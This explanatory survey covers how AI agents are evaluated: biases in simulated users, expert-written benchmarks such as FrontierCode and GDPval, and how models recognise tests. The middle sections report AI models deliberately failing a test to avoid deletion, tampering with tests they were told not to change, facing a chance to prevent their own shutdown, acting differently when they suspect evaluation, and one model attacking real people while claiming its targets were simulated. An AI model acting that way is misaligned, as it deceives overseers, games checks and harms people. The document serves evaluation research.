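Simulated users also tended to give more information at once. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, included 4.8 identifiers per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, while people included 2.6.

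When something went wrong, people were more likely than simulated users to complain or repeat themselves. In one airline task, the agent and the customer disagreed about which booking to change. The human customer kept replying that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right one, and meanwhile approved three extra bags on another booking. Zhou and colleagues counted such reactions by matching words in all of a customer's messages, not only those that followed a mistake, so the counts show a general difference in manner. The evidence about reactions to particular errors comes from selected examples.

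The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with human users. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, reaching 77.8% with one of them. That was the highest of 31 results, so the typical inflation in the success rate was less than 14 points. The agent succeeded less often with the four models trained specifically to imitate people or users than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

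Zhou and colleagues average six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four of the scores measure behaviour, one measures calibration error, and one measures how closely a model's ratings of the agent match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing groups of participants with one another gave 92.7, which is a realistic ceiling for a simulator.

For each kind of behaviour, the index compares a model's rate M with the human rate H:

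similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

The rates of polite messages in the table give GPT-4o a score of 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The score depends on the ratio of the two rates, so a rare behaviour counts as much as a common one. If people ask for clarification in 0.8% of messages and a simulator never does, the simulator scores zero for that behaviour, although the difference is less than one message in a hundred. A gap of 17 points on the index therefore does not imply any particular error in an agent's success rate.

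### More human behaviour does not guarantee more accurate scores

Both studies found that simulated users were too polite and that agents did somewhat worse with people. They differ on how inaccurate simulated success rates are on easy and hard tasks. With GPT-4o as the simulated user, the calibration error was 15.1 points in the first study and 9.6 in the second, where the error between groups of people was 8.1. The studies used different agents and tasks, but how they sorted tasks by difficulty probably matters too. Zhou and colleagues defined a task's difficulty as the agent's average success across all the simulators, so a few unlucky runs had much less influence.

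Zhou and colleagues' results also show that a simulator can behave unlike people and still give accurate success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 on the index but matched the human calibration error of 8.1 points, while GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 with an error of 17.2 points. When they instructed GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, its politeness moved closer to people's, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

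A more elaborate attempt to make simulated users realistic had the same problem. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) introduces PPol, which uses an automatic search to write personas that make a simulated user resemble people in recorded conversations. Human judges took PPol's simulated users for people 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for τ-bench's standard simulated user.

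Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, then checked whether such personas bring an agent's success rate closer to its rate with people. They compared the standard prompt with PPol, RealUserSim (another persona method), and their own method, CUE. The human results came from 483 of Zhou and colleagues' conversations. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each simulated success rate and the human one.

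| Instructions for the simulated user | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard prompt | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| PPol | 45 | 22 | 34 |
| RealUserSim | 43 | 11 | 32 |
| CUE | 35 | 9 | 12 |

PPol increased the error with all three models, and CUE clearly reduced it with only one. Kantharuban and Mueller had to adapt the competing methods to their own set-up, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage, but their own method did not consistently beat the standard prompt either. A persona can make a model write like a person and also make it worse at pursuing the customer's goal. Designers who want accurate success rates therefore have to compare the rates themselves rather than rely on a convincing style.

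### Participants with a script

The people in both experiments were playing customers and had to remember what their character wanted, which can be hard. In one of the shop tasks, the customer has only $1,131 of credit left and wants to split the payment between two cards. If that is impossible, he wants to know which item is the most expensive and cancel it. If that fails, he wants to switch to the cheapest version of everything, but only if that lowers the total enough. Otherwise, he wants to cancel the whole order. A real customer might forget to ask something, but would not fail by misreading instructions.

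Such mistakes apparently had a large effect on the results. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% and 40.0% of the failures, respectively. They see the human errors as ambiguity and misunderstanding that agents will meet in practice. Some probably are, but others come from people acting out a script. The 45.2% success rate may therefore underestimate how well the agent would do with customers who know what they want.

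Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 review the conversations and kept only those in which the participant had played the role well enough. This filter removes careless participants, but it may also remove some of the confusion and inconsistency that the study was meant to measure. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted.

Participants often disagreed with τ-bench's checker about whether a task had succeeded. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the checker failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. Neither the participants' opinions nor the checker's results are reliable by themselves, because participants could not inspect the final database and the checker has the grading faults that Zhu and colleagues found. An experiment that keeps the checker fixed shows how its results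 change with the user, which is not quite the same as how often customers get what they need.

To make role-play less rigid, the live trial in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* gave participants facts step by step as the conversation went on, with cards that suggested what to do next. This stops people from copying all the details of a script into their first message. But a language model wrote the cards during the conversation, so a model still influenced when the agent learned each fact.

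With recorded conversations from real users, people don't have to role-play. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used 351 sessions in which people worked with agents on their own projects, such as web apps and games. A model then played each user in a new session, based on a profile of what that person had wanted. If the new agent does something the original one did not, the recording cannot show how the real person would have responded.

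Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately made simulated users worse in ten ways, such as by making them approve broken work or favour a particular agent. Three existing sets of quality measures detected only five or six of the ten faults. Their own set detected all ten, but they had designed it with these faults in mind. One part of it, which compares overall behaviour with that of real users, gave better scores when the simulated users stopped too early, because the normal simulated users talked for longer than people and cutting them off made their conversation lengths more realistic.

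### When simulated users are good enough

People are too expensive to use in every test. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a conversation with a paid participant cost $5.33 for mathematics tutoring and $6.50 for help with writing, while a simulated one cost about $0.10. A team can also rerun the same simulated customers whenever it changes its agent, whereas new participants would differ from the earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues criticize simulated users but still recommend them for fast experiments and broad comparisons, with people completing a smaller set of tasks as a check.

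Running more simulated conversations reduces chance variation but cannot correct bias. If simulated customers are too helpful, a thousand conversations will give a precise but wrong estimate of the success rate. Such customers can also distort a comparison between two agents, because a customer who volunteers all the relevant information removes the advantage of an agent that is good at asking questions.

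Seshadri and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues each tested only one agent with people, so their studies can't show whether simulated users rank agents correctly. Dou and colleagues provide evidence on ranking from 909 conversations between people and nine AI assistants. They compared people's ratings with those from simulated conversations. With a basic prompt that had the simulated user reason before each message, the Spearman correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. When the simulated user also received a profile of the person it was imitating, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

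These figures support using simulation to separate strong assistants from weak ones, but they are weaker evidence that it can separate assistants of similar quality. For writing, people rated the two Phi-3 models lower and all the other assistants about the same, so part of the agreement may come from the simulation also rating those two lower. The profiles came from the human conversations that the simulation was supposed to match, so a team without such conversations could not write them. The assistants did not have to use tools or change records, and they were scored by ratings of quality, which may not follow the same pattern as an agent's success rate.

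There is less evidence on order for agents that use tools. *HAS-Bench* (2026) compared a GPT-4.1 agent working alone to the same agent helped by a simulated person. The help improved results on 60 tasks, whichever of four models played the person. This shows that a broad conclusion can hold when the simulator changes, but the check involved no real people.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tested two agents with people. One had trained on conversations with the standard simulated user, the other on a mixture of those and conversations with PPol's more varied users. The agent trained on the mixture did better with a separate set of difficult simulated customers and in 239 live chats with people, where it succeeded 36.4% of the time against 29.5% for the other agent. Both tests ranked the agents in the same order, but with about 120 live chats per agent, the 7-point difference has a margin of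 error of roughly 12 points either way. The result also suggests that PPol can be useful for training, even though Kantharuban and Mueller got inaccurate success rates with it.

### Whether a simulator follows its instructions

Designers can find some faults in a simulated user without recruiting anyone, by checking whether it follows the benchmark's instructions. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested seven models as simulated users on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for most tasks, such as not revealing a phone number before the agent asks for it, then graded the conversations. A model's score is the share of conversations in which it met every criterion.

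The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model simulated the user. GPT-5.4 mini accounts for about half of that 15-point range, since the other six models gave rates between 72.0% and 79.6%. In 24.4% of the conversations that the agent passed, the simulated user had not followed its instructions.

The simulated customers' most common fault was giving information too early. In one telephone-support task, Qwen3.6-35B, playing the customer, opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and his phone number, although it had been told to wait for the agent to ask. Giving information early lowered the agent's success rate by only 4 points on average, while abandoning or changing the customer's goal lowered it by 52. But in successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer revealed too much, so a designer who looks only at success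 rates would miss that the agent had less to do.

A simulator chosen this way need not be expensive. Gemma-31B followed all its instructions in 84.5% of conversations, at about $0.02 each, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 86.4%, at about three times the price. Claude's grading is not fully reliable, however. In 54 telephone-support conversations, the simulated user failed to carry out a required action on the phone, and in 23 of them Claude still marked every criterion as met.

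Jain and Sandhu stress that their score does not measure likeness to people. A high score and likeness to people both call for less early disclosure, because people give fewer details at once than most simulators, but the two goals conflict on other points. Many of Seshadri and colleagues' participants failed because they misunderstood or left out part of their instructions, and a simulator that did the same would get a low score. A simulator that follows its instructions is better for testing whether an agent can handle a precisely specified request. To estimate how often the agent will succeed with customers who forget things and contradict themselves, a team needs conversations with such customers.

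## Whether models recognise artificial tests and act differently in them

An agent may also recognise from a simulated customer's artificial manners that the customer isn't real. How much this matters depends on what the test measures. Recognising the test does little by itself to raise a score for ability, because an agent that knows a bug report comes from a benchmark still has to fix the bug. A test of conduct measures what the agent chooses to do, such as whether it admits or hides a mistake. If the agent thinks the situation is staged, its choice may be a poor guide to what it would do in real use.

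Tests of ability may understate what a model can do, because a model can fail on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out the correct answers to a test and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

The yes-or-no items that Perez and colleagues generated in 2022 resembled a questionnaire. Newer behavioural tests place an agent in a simulated scenario, and a model often generates most of it. In Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for such tests, a researcher writes a short outline, and an auditor model then writes the setting, plays the user and simulates the results of tool calls as the tested model responds.

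### What gives a scene away

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates cues that a scenario is a test into those that come from poor staging and those that come from the situation itself. Poor staging includes implausible users, inconsistent tool results and obviously planted temptations, which designers can usually fix. Unusual authority, access to secrets and contradictory goals are part of the situation, and removing them would often mean the scenario no longer tested the intended behaviour.

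In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026), Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger had Claude Sonnet 4.5 pick out the generated coding session from a pair, then examined its reasons for cues that a session was artificial. The reasons included sessions that were "too clean", odd user behaviour, artificial pressure and inconsistent tool results. Anthropic's researchers revised Petri's outlines in ways that point to further cues. They added specific and varied names and places, removed remarks implying that nobody was watching, and made temptations appear later and less conveniently.

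Ordinary agent benchmarks have similar oddities. In one AgentSynth task, a student sets a reminder for a graduation ten months in the past. A real user is unlikely to do this, although an agent might carry out the instruction without reasoning about it.

Better wording alone may not make tests more realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to give the auditor more lifelike user messages. Single messages became harder to tell from real ones, but whole conversations did not, because their scenarios were still harmful and their structure was still unnatural.

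Some real conversations contain the same cues. When Sonnet 4.5 compared pairs of real transcripts, it tended to mistake the harmful ones for tests. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A test of how a model handles a harmful request therefore can't look entirely ordinary, since a real harmful request would look suspicious too.

### How researchers measure recognition

The simplest evidence that a model recognises a test is what it writes. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Researchers now use judging models to find such remarks in an agent's reasoning. In *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated workplace, the judges count reasoning that treats the people or the company as fictional, mentions a grader, or considers how to behave under observation. The word "evaluate" alone does not count,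 since an agent may use it only to note when the simulation will next update.

Models often recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. An evaluator who counted only disclosures would have wrongly concluded that recognition had fallen.

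Another method is to show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in an early study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). The answers mean little without real conversations for comparison, because a model that calls every transcript a test will identify all the tests correctly. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

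Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI made a much larger comparison of this kind in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, with about 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations as the comparison set. GPT-5.2 produced all the responses, and a separate copy classified each record as real use or a test. Other monitors searched the reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and for metagaming (reasoning about how it is being overseen or graded).

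| Material | Classified as a test | States that it is an alignment test | Metagaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics contest | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
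| OpenAI's private coding tasks | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| OpenAI's private questions | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The first column shows how well GPT-5.2 recognises tests when asked, not whether it thinks about being tested while it works. The model relied largely on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`, so its near-perfect accuracy does not show that it could spot a carefully disguised test. Familiarity with published benchmarks does not fully explain this accuracy, because the model recognised private benchmarks almost as often.

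Even a 5% false-alarm rate matters when tests are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, this detector would flag that test along with about 54 real conversations. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would also behave well in the real conversations it mistook for tests. Many of the false alarms are understandable, because most involved users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

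Kissane and colleagues prefer to show a judge one test transcript and one real transcript and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of these pairs in which the judge picks the test. If the judge could not tell them apart, the win rate would be 50%. This method avoids having to set a threshold for suspicion, but the result depends heavily on which real transcripts are used. Kissane and colleagues used only 25 to 30, and in one set all of them came from the first author's coding sessions. The judge also compares two transcripts, whereas a model in use sees only one conversation.

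Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

### Whether recognition changes conduct

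By Anthropic's definition, a score of 6 or more means that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. A simple formula shows why both matter. If an agent recognises a share *a* of test runs, and misbehaves at rate *m*₁ in those runs and *m*₀ in the rest, then

measured misconduct = *a m*₁ + (1 − *a*) *m*₀.

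If the runs are otherwise alike and the agent never suspects a test in real use, its rate in real use is *m*₀, and recognition distorts the measured rate by *a*(*m*₁ − *m*₀). With invented figures of 40% for *a*, 2% for *m*₁ and 10% for *m*₀, the measured rate is 6.8% instead of 10%. The distortion is zero if the agent behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, even if it recognises every one.

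To measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the model's awareness, or the cues behind it, and keep everything else the same. Comparing runs in which the model voices suspicion with runs in which it doesn't is not enough, because a blatant temptation may make the model both more suspicious and more likely to misbehave.

Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, tried to do this by rewording prompts. They started with 371 short role-plays in which a character usually has a reason to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of each in a more conversational style. The version that looked most like real use was then selected by a probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal activity of a model, in this case Llama 3.3 70B. Six models answered both the original and the selected version, and judging models labelled each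 answer as honest, deceptive or a refusal.

| Model | Deceptive, original | Deceptive, rewritten | Refusals, original | Refusals, rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 55% | 0% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 55% | 3% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 26% | 38% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 40% | 22% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 70% | 2% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 76% | 8% | 10% |

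Deception fell by about 25 percentage points on average when the prompt looked less like a test. This is the opposite of the usual worry, that models behave better when they suspect a test. For these prompts, the figures show that benchmarks underestimate how trustworthy models are, although Xiong and colleagues present their work as evidence that benchmarks overestimate it.

The rewriting also changed what the model had to do. In one original prompt, Claude plays an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame. When the manager asks what happened, Claude invents technical problems. In the rewritten version, the employee asks Claude what to tell the manager, and Claude recommends taking responsibility. Playing a liar on request is different from advising someone to lie, so Claude could have had the same standards both times. In another pair, the employee in the original prompt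 wants to spread "false rumors" about a colleague, but in the rewritten version wants to "reinforce negative perceptions" of her work, which need not involve saying anything false.

The rewritten prompts did not look much like real use, either. The share that passed the probe's threshold rose only from 14.8% to 26.4%. As a control, Xiong and colleagues reworded prompts at random, which left the share at 15.1%, but they did not test whether this changed the models' behaviour. A more useful control would turn the role-plays into requests for advice while keeping their test-like format. If deception fell as much as it did with the rewritten prompts, realism would not be the cause.

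Changing the awareness itself gave the opposite result. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) also states that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. These findings support the usual worry more strongly than Xiong and colleagues' experiment counts against it, though the direction of the effect could still differ between models and kinds of misconduct.

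A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

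A model may remark that the scene is fake but behave as it does for another reason. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good conduct is harder to interpret, since a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested.

### Making generated scenes more realistic

Anthropic added a realism classifier to Petri, and researchers revised the outlines by hand. The classifier, another model, checks what the auditor is about to do and requests a rewrite if it seems implausible. Among Claude models, the median relative fall in evaluation awareness was 37.2% with the classifier alone, 21.7% with the revised outlines alone and 47.3% with both. A fall of 47.3% would reduce a rate of 40% to about 21%, so models would still recognise many scenes as tests. The researchers had also used models'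 stated suspicions as their guide, and Anthropic says it has no concrete evidence of how much unstated recognition fell.

Rates of misconduct stayed broadly similar for most of the ten models tested, but this is not strong evidence that recognition has no effect. In the invented example above, halving recognition would raise measured misconduct only from 6.8% to 8.4%, and a team would need thousands of runs to detect that difference.

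Drastic action that nobody had asked for did become less common in several models. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that some models had probably missed the temptations, which now came later and among more mundane material. A more realistic scene can therefore lower measured misconduct just by making the opportunity harder to notice.

Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), tool definitions and code. They used five debugging tasks in which one software test was impossible to pass and the user had told the agent not to change the tests. The average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests about as often as before. With 50 audits per version, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 12 to 20 points if tampering occurred in 10% to 50% of them, so a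 moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The judge also still identified the artificial test in about two thirds of pairs, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is being tested.

Real materials helped much less when the story was suspicious. In another scenario, the agent learns that a newer model will replace it and has a chance to prevent its own shutdown. With the original story, the win rate was close to zero even when the materials were real. Rewriting the story alone raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it to 19.3%.

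Dish, a later add-on to Petri, can test a model with the system prompt and surrounding software it has in actual use. Anthropic has also integrated Petri with Bloom, a tool for testing a chosen behaviour in more depth.

### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues use real conversations instead of inventing a user. They take a conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have a new model write the next reply. Graders then check the replies for misbehaviour, and the researchers use the rates to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release. GPT-5.2 took these replayed conversations for tests about as rarely as it did real conversations.

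This comparison used GPT-5.2's earlier conversations, so the previous replies were in its own style. A new model might notice replies it would not have written. The replayed conversations also contain mostly ordinary requests, so the fact that they were rarely recognised as tests doesn't show that a replay could make a rare and dangerous dilemma look real.

Replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of some kind of prohibited content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. A set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays were not clearly more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Their largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and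 the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay set-up and the real product.

Agents are harder to replay because their files and online services may have changed, and an untested agent could do damage on live systems. A model therefore simulated the tools' responses for internal coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. That rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of online services. A generated environment can be very convincing when it stays close to a real case. It is probably less convincing when the new agent acts very differently from the original one, because the original session then gives the simulator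 less relevant information.

Privacy limits which conversations developers can replay. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details automatically. For their ChatGPT forecasts, they excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts and traffic from other companies' software. They also excluded conversations with attached files from these forecasts, for technical reasons. The remaining conversations would give a business little direct evidence of how an agent will treat its customers.

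Outside researchers usually have no access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI notes that people who volunteer their chats may not represent more sensitive uses, and that people's use of AI has changed since the conversations were collected.

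Rare failures are hard to find even with full access. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Researchers who want to study such failures need to stage them or select unusual conversations.

### Whether human authorship helps

GPT-5.2 classified almost all AIME questions and SWE-bench tasks as tests, even though people write the AIME questions and the SWE-bench tasks come from bug reports that people wrote for each other. Human authorship doesn't prevent a model from recognising a test that is formatted like one. It might still make a staged workplace or a worried customer more convincing, but none of these experiments measured that, because none compared human-written and model-written versions of the same scenes.

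The closest evidence is indirect. Hand-revised outlines reduced recognition in Petri, but a model still played the user and the tools. Kissane and colleagues' larger gains came from prompts and code that people had made for actual use, rather than from scenarios people wrote for a test. Real material seems to make the setting more convincing, whoever writes the scenario, but a suspicious scenario can look like a test even when a real user wrote it.

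Researchers could measure the effect of authorship by having people and a model write scenes from the same outlines, with the same dilemma, and mixing these with comparable real conversations. They would have to vary the author of the user's messages separately from the source of the files and tool results, because an agent could recognise a test from an inconsistent database even if the messages were well written. They would also have to record both whether the agent recognises the test and how it acts, since it may behave the same way even in scenes it mistakes for real more often.

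## Tasks written by experts or drawn from real use

Kissane and colleagues got their most convincing tests by using prompts and code from actual work. Many designers base the whole task on real work, either by asking specialists to write it or by collecting a job someone has already done. Steunebrink argues that tasks in such benchmarks should have real value to a business or industry, and that specialists should write or at least specify them. Steunebrink also wants the tasks to be at the edge of what current systems can do, and the results to show where an agent fails as well as its average score.

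Specialists have the clearest advantage in deciding what counts as success. They know which errors would make work unusable and which departures from the reference solution don't matter. Steunebrink classifies grading criteria along four axes and separates the origin of a criterion from the method of checking it. For example, a lawyer can decide that a contract must limit the client's liability, and a program or language model can check whether it does. Steunebrink also recommends comparing the checker's verdicts with those of human judges and testing the checker on submissions whose correct verdict is known.

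Steunebrink uses two benchmarks as illustrations, ExpertCrowd-SWE for coding and Top-MC for management consulting. ExpertCrowd is Toptal AI's platform for training and improving AI models, according to ExpertCrowd's *Top-MC Benchmark Released, Exposes Frontier Model Limitations in Management Consulting* (2026). Such a business benefits if developers believe that good tasks need experts.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, published a guide, *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), that advises builders to start from existing tasks, environments and tools, and to spend their effort on domain expertise and validation. A Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), describes the guide's worked example, in which a physics laboratory wants an agent to fit curves to the peaks in Raman spectra. These spectra show how a graphene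 sample scatters laser light. The builders adapted a public Terminal-Bench task and made eight artificial spectra.

The builders then wrote a shortcut script that read off the height of each peak without fitting any curves. It got the expected defect ratio right on all eight spectra, so a checker that tested only the ratio would have given it full marks. They added a check on the fitted values for each peak. This required knowing that a correct ratio doesn't prove a correct analysis, but it didn't require spectra from a real laboratory. The example also shows why Steunebrink wants diagnostic results. Of 13 failed runs by the model gpt-oss-120b, 11 left no results file and two contained a wrong fit.

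### Code that a maintainer would accept

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, asked maintainers of 36 open-source projects to write tasks for their own code. The resulting benchmark, FrontierCode, tests whether maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, would accept an agent's work. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers produced 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each, for a total of at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. By comparison, AgentSynth's tasks cost about ten cents each in model fees.

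For each task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks as blockers those that a change must meet to be accepted. An agent that misses a blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. One task asks for a single function that prints every warning in a C++ program, and the maintainer made this requirement a blocker. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is the same, so a test of behaviour would pass it. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place.

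An auditor might object that the instruction doesn't mention multi-line warnings. Several of the SWE-Bench Pro faults involved the same kind of omission, where the tests enforced a requirement that the instruction left out. Lu and colleagues expect an agent to infer the maintainer's intent, as a human contributor would. That is reasonable if most maintainers would reject the same code, but less so if the criterion reflects one person's taste. Having several maintainers of a project judge the same changes would help show which is the case.

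Each task writer also tests their own criteria by trying to pass with a lazy or deliberately wrong solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes. Cognition reports 81% fewer errors than other benchmarks, but it's unclear what this measures, because Cognition describes it in one place as fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro and in another as fewer wrong verdicts of any kind than "other leading benchmarks".

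*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes change requests written by practising engineers. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Before a task is released, its reference solution must score 1 and the untouched project must score 0. The second requirement rules out the fault that let an agent pass τ-bench tasks by doing nothing. For nearly half the tasks, the checker must also correctly classify alternative, lazy or adversarial solutions.

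OpenAI's GDPval (2025) covers a wider range of work. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output and chose occupations in each that account for a large share of wages and are done mostly on a computer. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations then wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering plan. Other professionals compare a model's result with a human expert's without being told which is which.

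| Benchmark | Who writes the tasks | Tasks | Who or what grades | Leading result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierCode, first version | Maintainers of the projects | 150 | Tests, fixed rules and a model | Claude Opus 4.8: 51.8% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Practising engineers | 100 | Weighted criteria, mostly programs | Claude Opus 5.5: 67.3% |
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | 1,320 | Professionals, blind | At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 equalled or beat the expert in just under half of comparisons |

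FrontierCode has changed since its launch in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, results for version 1.1 cover only two of the original three subsets. Cognition released version 2.0 in October. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's November comparison on version 2.0, but its 49.1% isn't comparable with the launch scores.

GDPval results also appear as Elo ratings, which work differently from a success rate. The ratings come from head-to-head judgements between models' outputs and have no fixed maximum, as *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a lead of *d* points should win a share

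1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of its comparisons. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, whether both models' work is excellent or neither's is usable. A company choosing between two models can use that number, but it needs the comparison with human work to judge whether either is good enough.

### Hard tasks are not typical tasks

Steunebrink's requirement that tasks be at the edge of current ability makes sense for comparing models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that most of a benchmark's power to separate systems comes from the tasks near that edge, because tasks that everyone passes or everyone fails give no information about order. FrontierCode's launch scores illustrate this. Cognition published averages for the hardest 50 tasks, the hardest 100 and all 150, and simple subtraction gives approximate scores for each group of 50:

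| FrontierCode tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardest 50 | 13% | 4% | 10 points |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% | 27 points |
| Easiest 50 | 87% | 79% | 8 points |

The middle group separates these two models almost three times as well as the hardest group does. Cognition nevertheless gives most prominence to the hardest group, where scores are lowest. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 argues that aiming for the lowest possible scores at launch harms benchmarking in the long run, and that designers should instead consider every way to raise a score, since developers will eventually find the simplest ones. A benchmark can be hard because the work is hard or because the checker has an odd requirement, and a low score alone does not distinguish the two.

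Selecting for difficulty also conflicts with selecting for value, because much valuable work is routine and agents may already do it well. Pigott chose the final 100 tasks for their difficulty to current frontier models, so the leading score of 67.3% probably underestimates how often the same agent could handle an ordinary change request. Selecting for difficulty can also affect the ranking. If designers keep the tasks that a particular model fails, they lower that model's score more than the scores of models not used in the selection.

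### Chance error in small sets

Expert tasks are expensive, so there are usually few of them. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 independent tasks. The standard error of its success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far in each direction:

50% ± 1.96 × 5 = 50% ± 9.8 points.

The agent's success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Halving that range would take four times as many tasks, increasing the number from 100 to 400. At FrontierCode's 40 hours per task, the extra 300 would take another 12,000 hours of experts' time.

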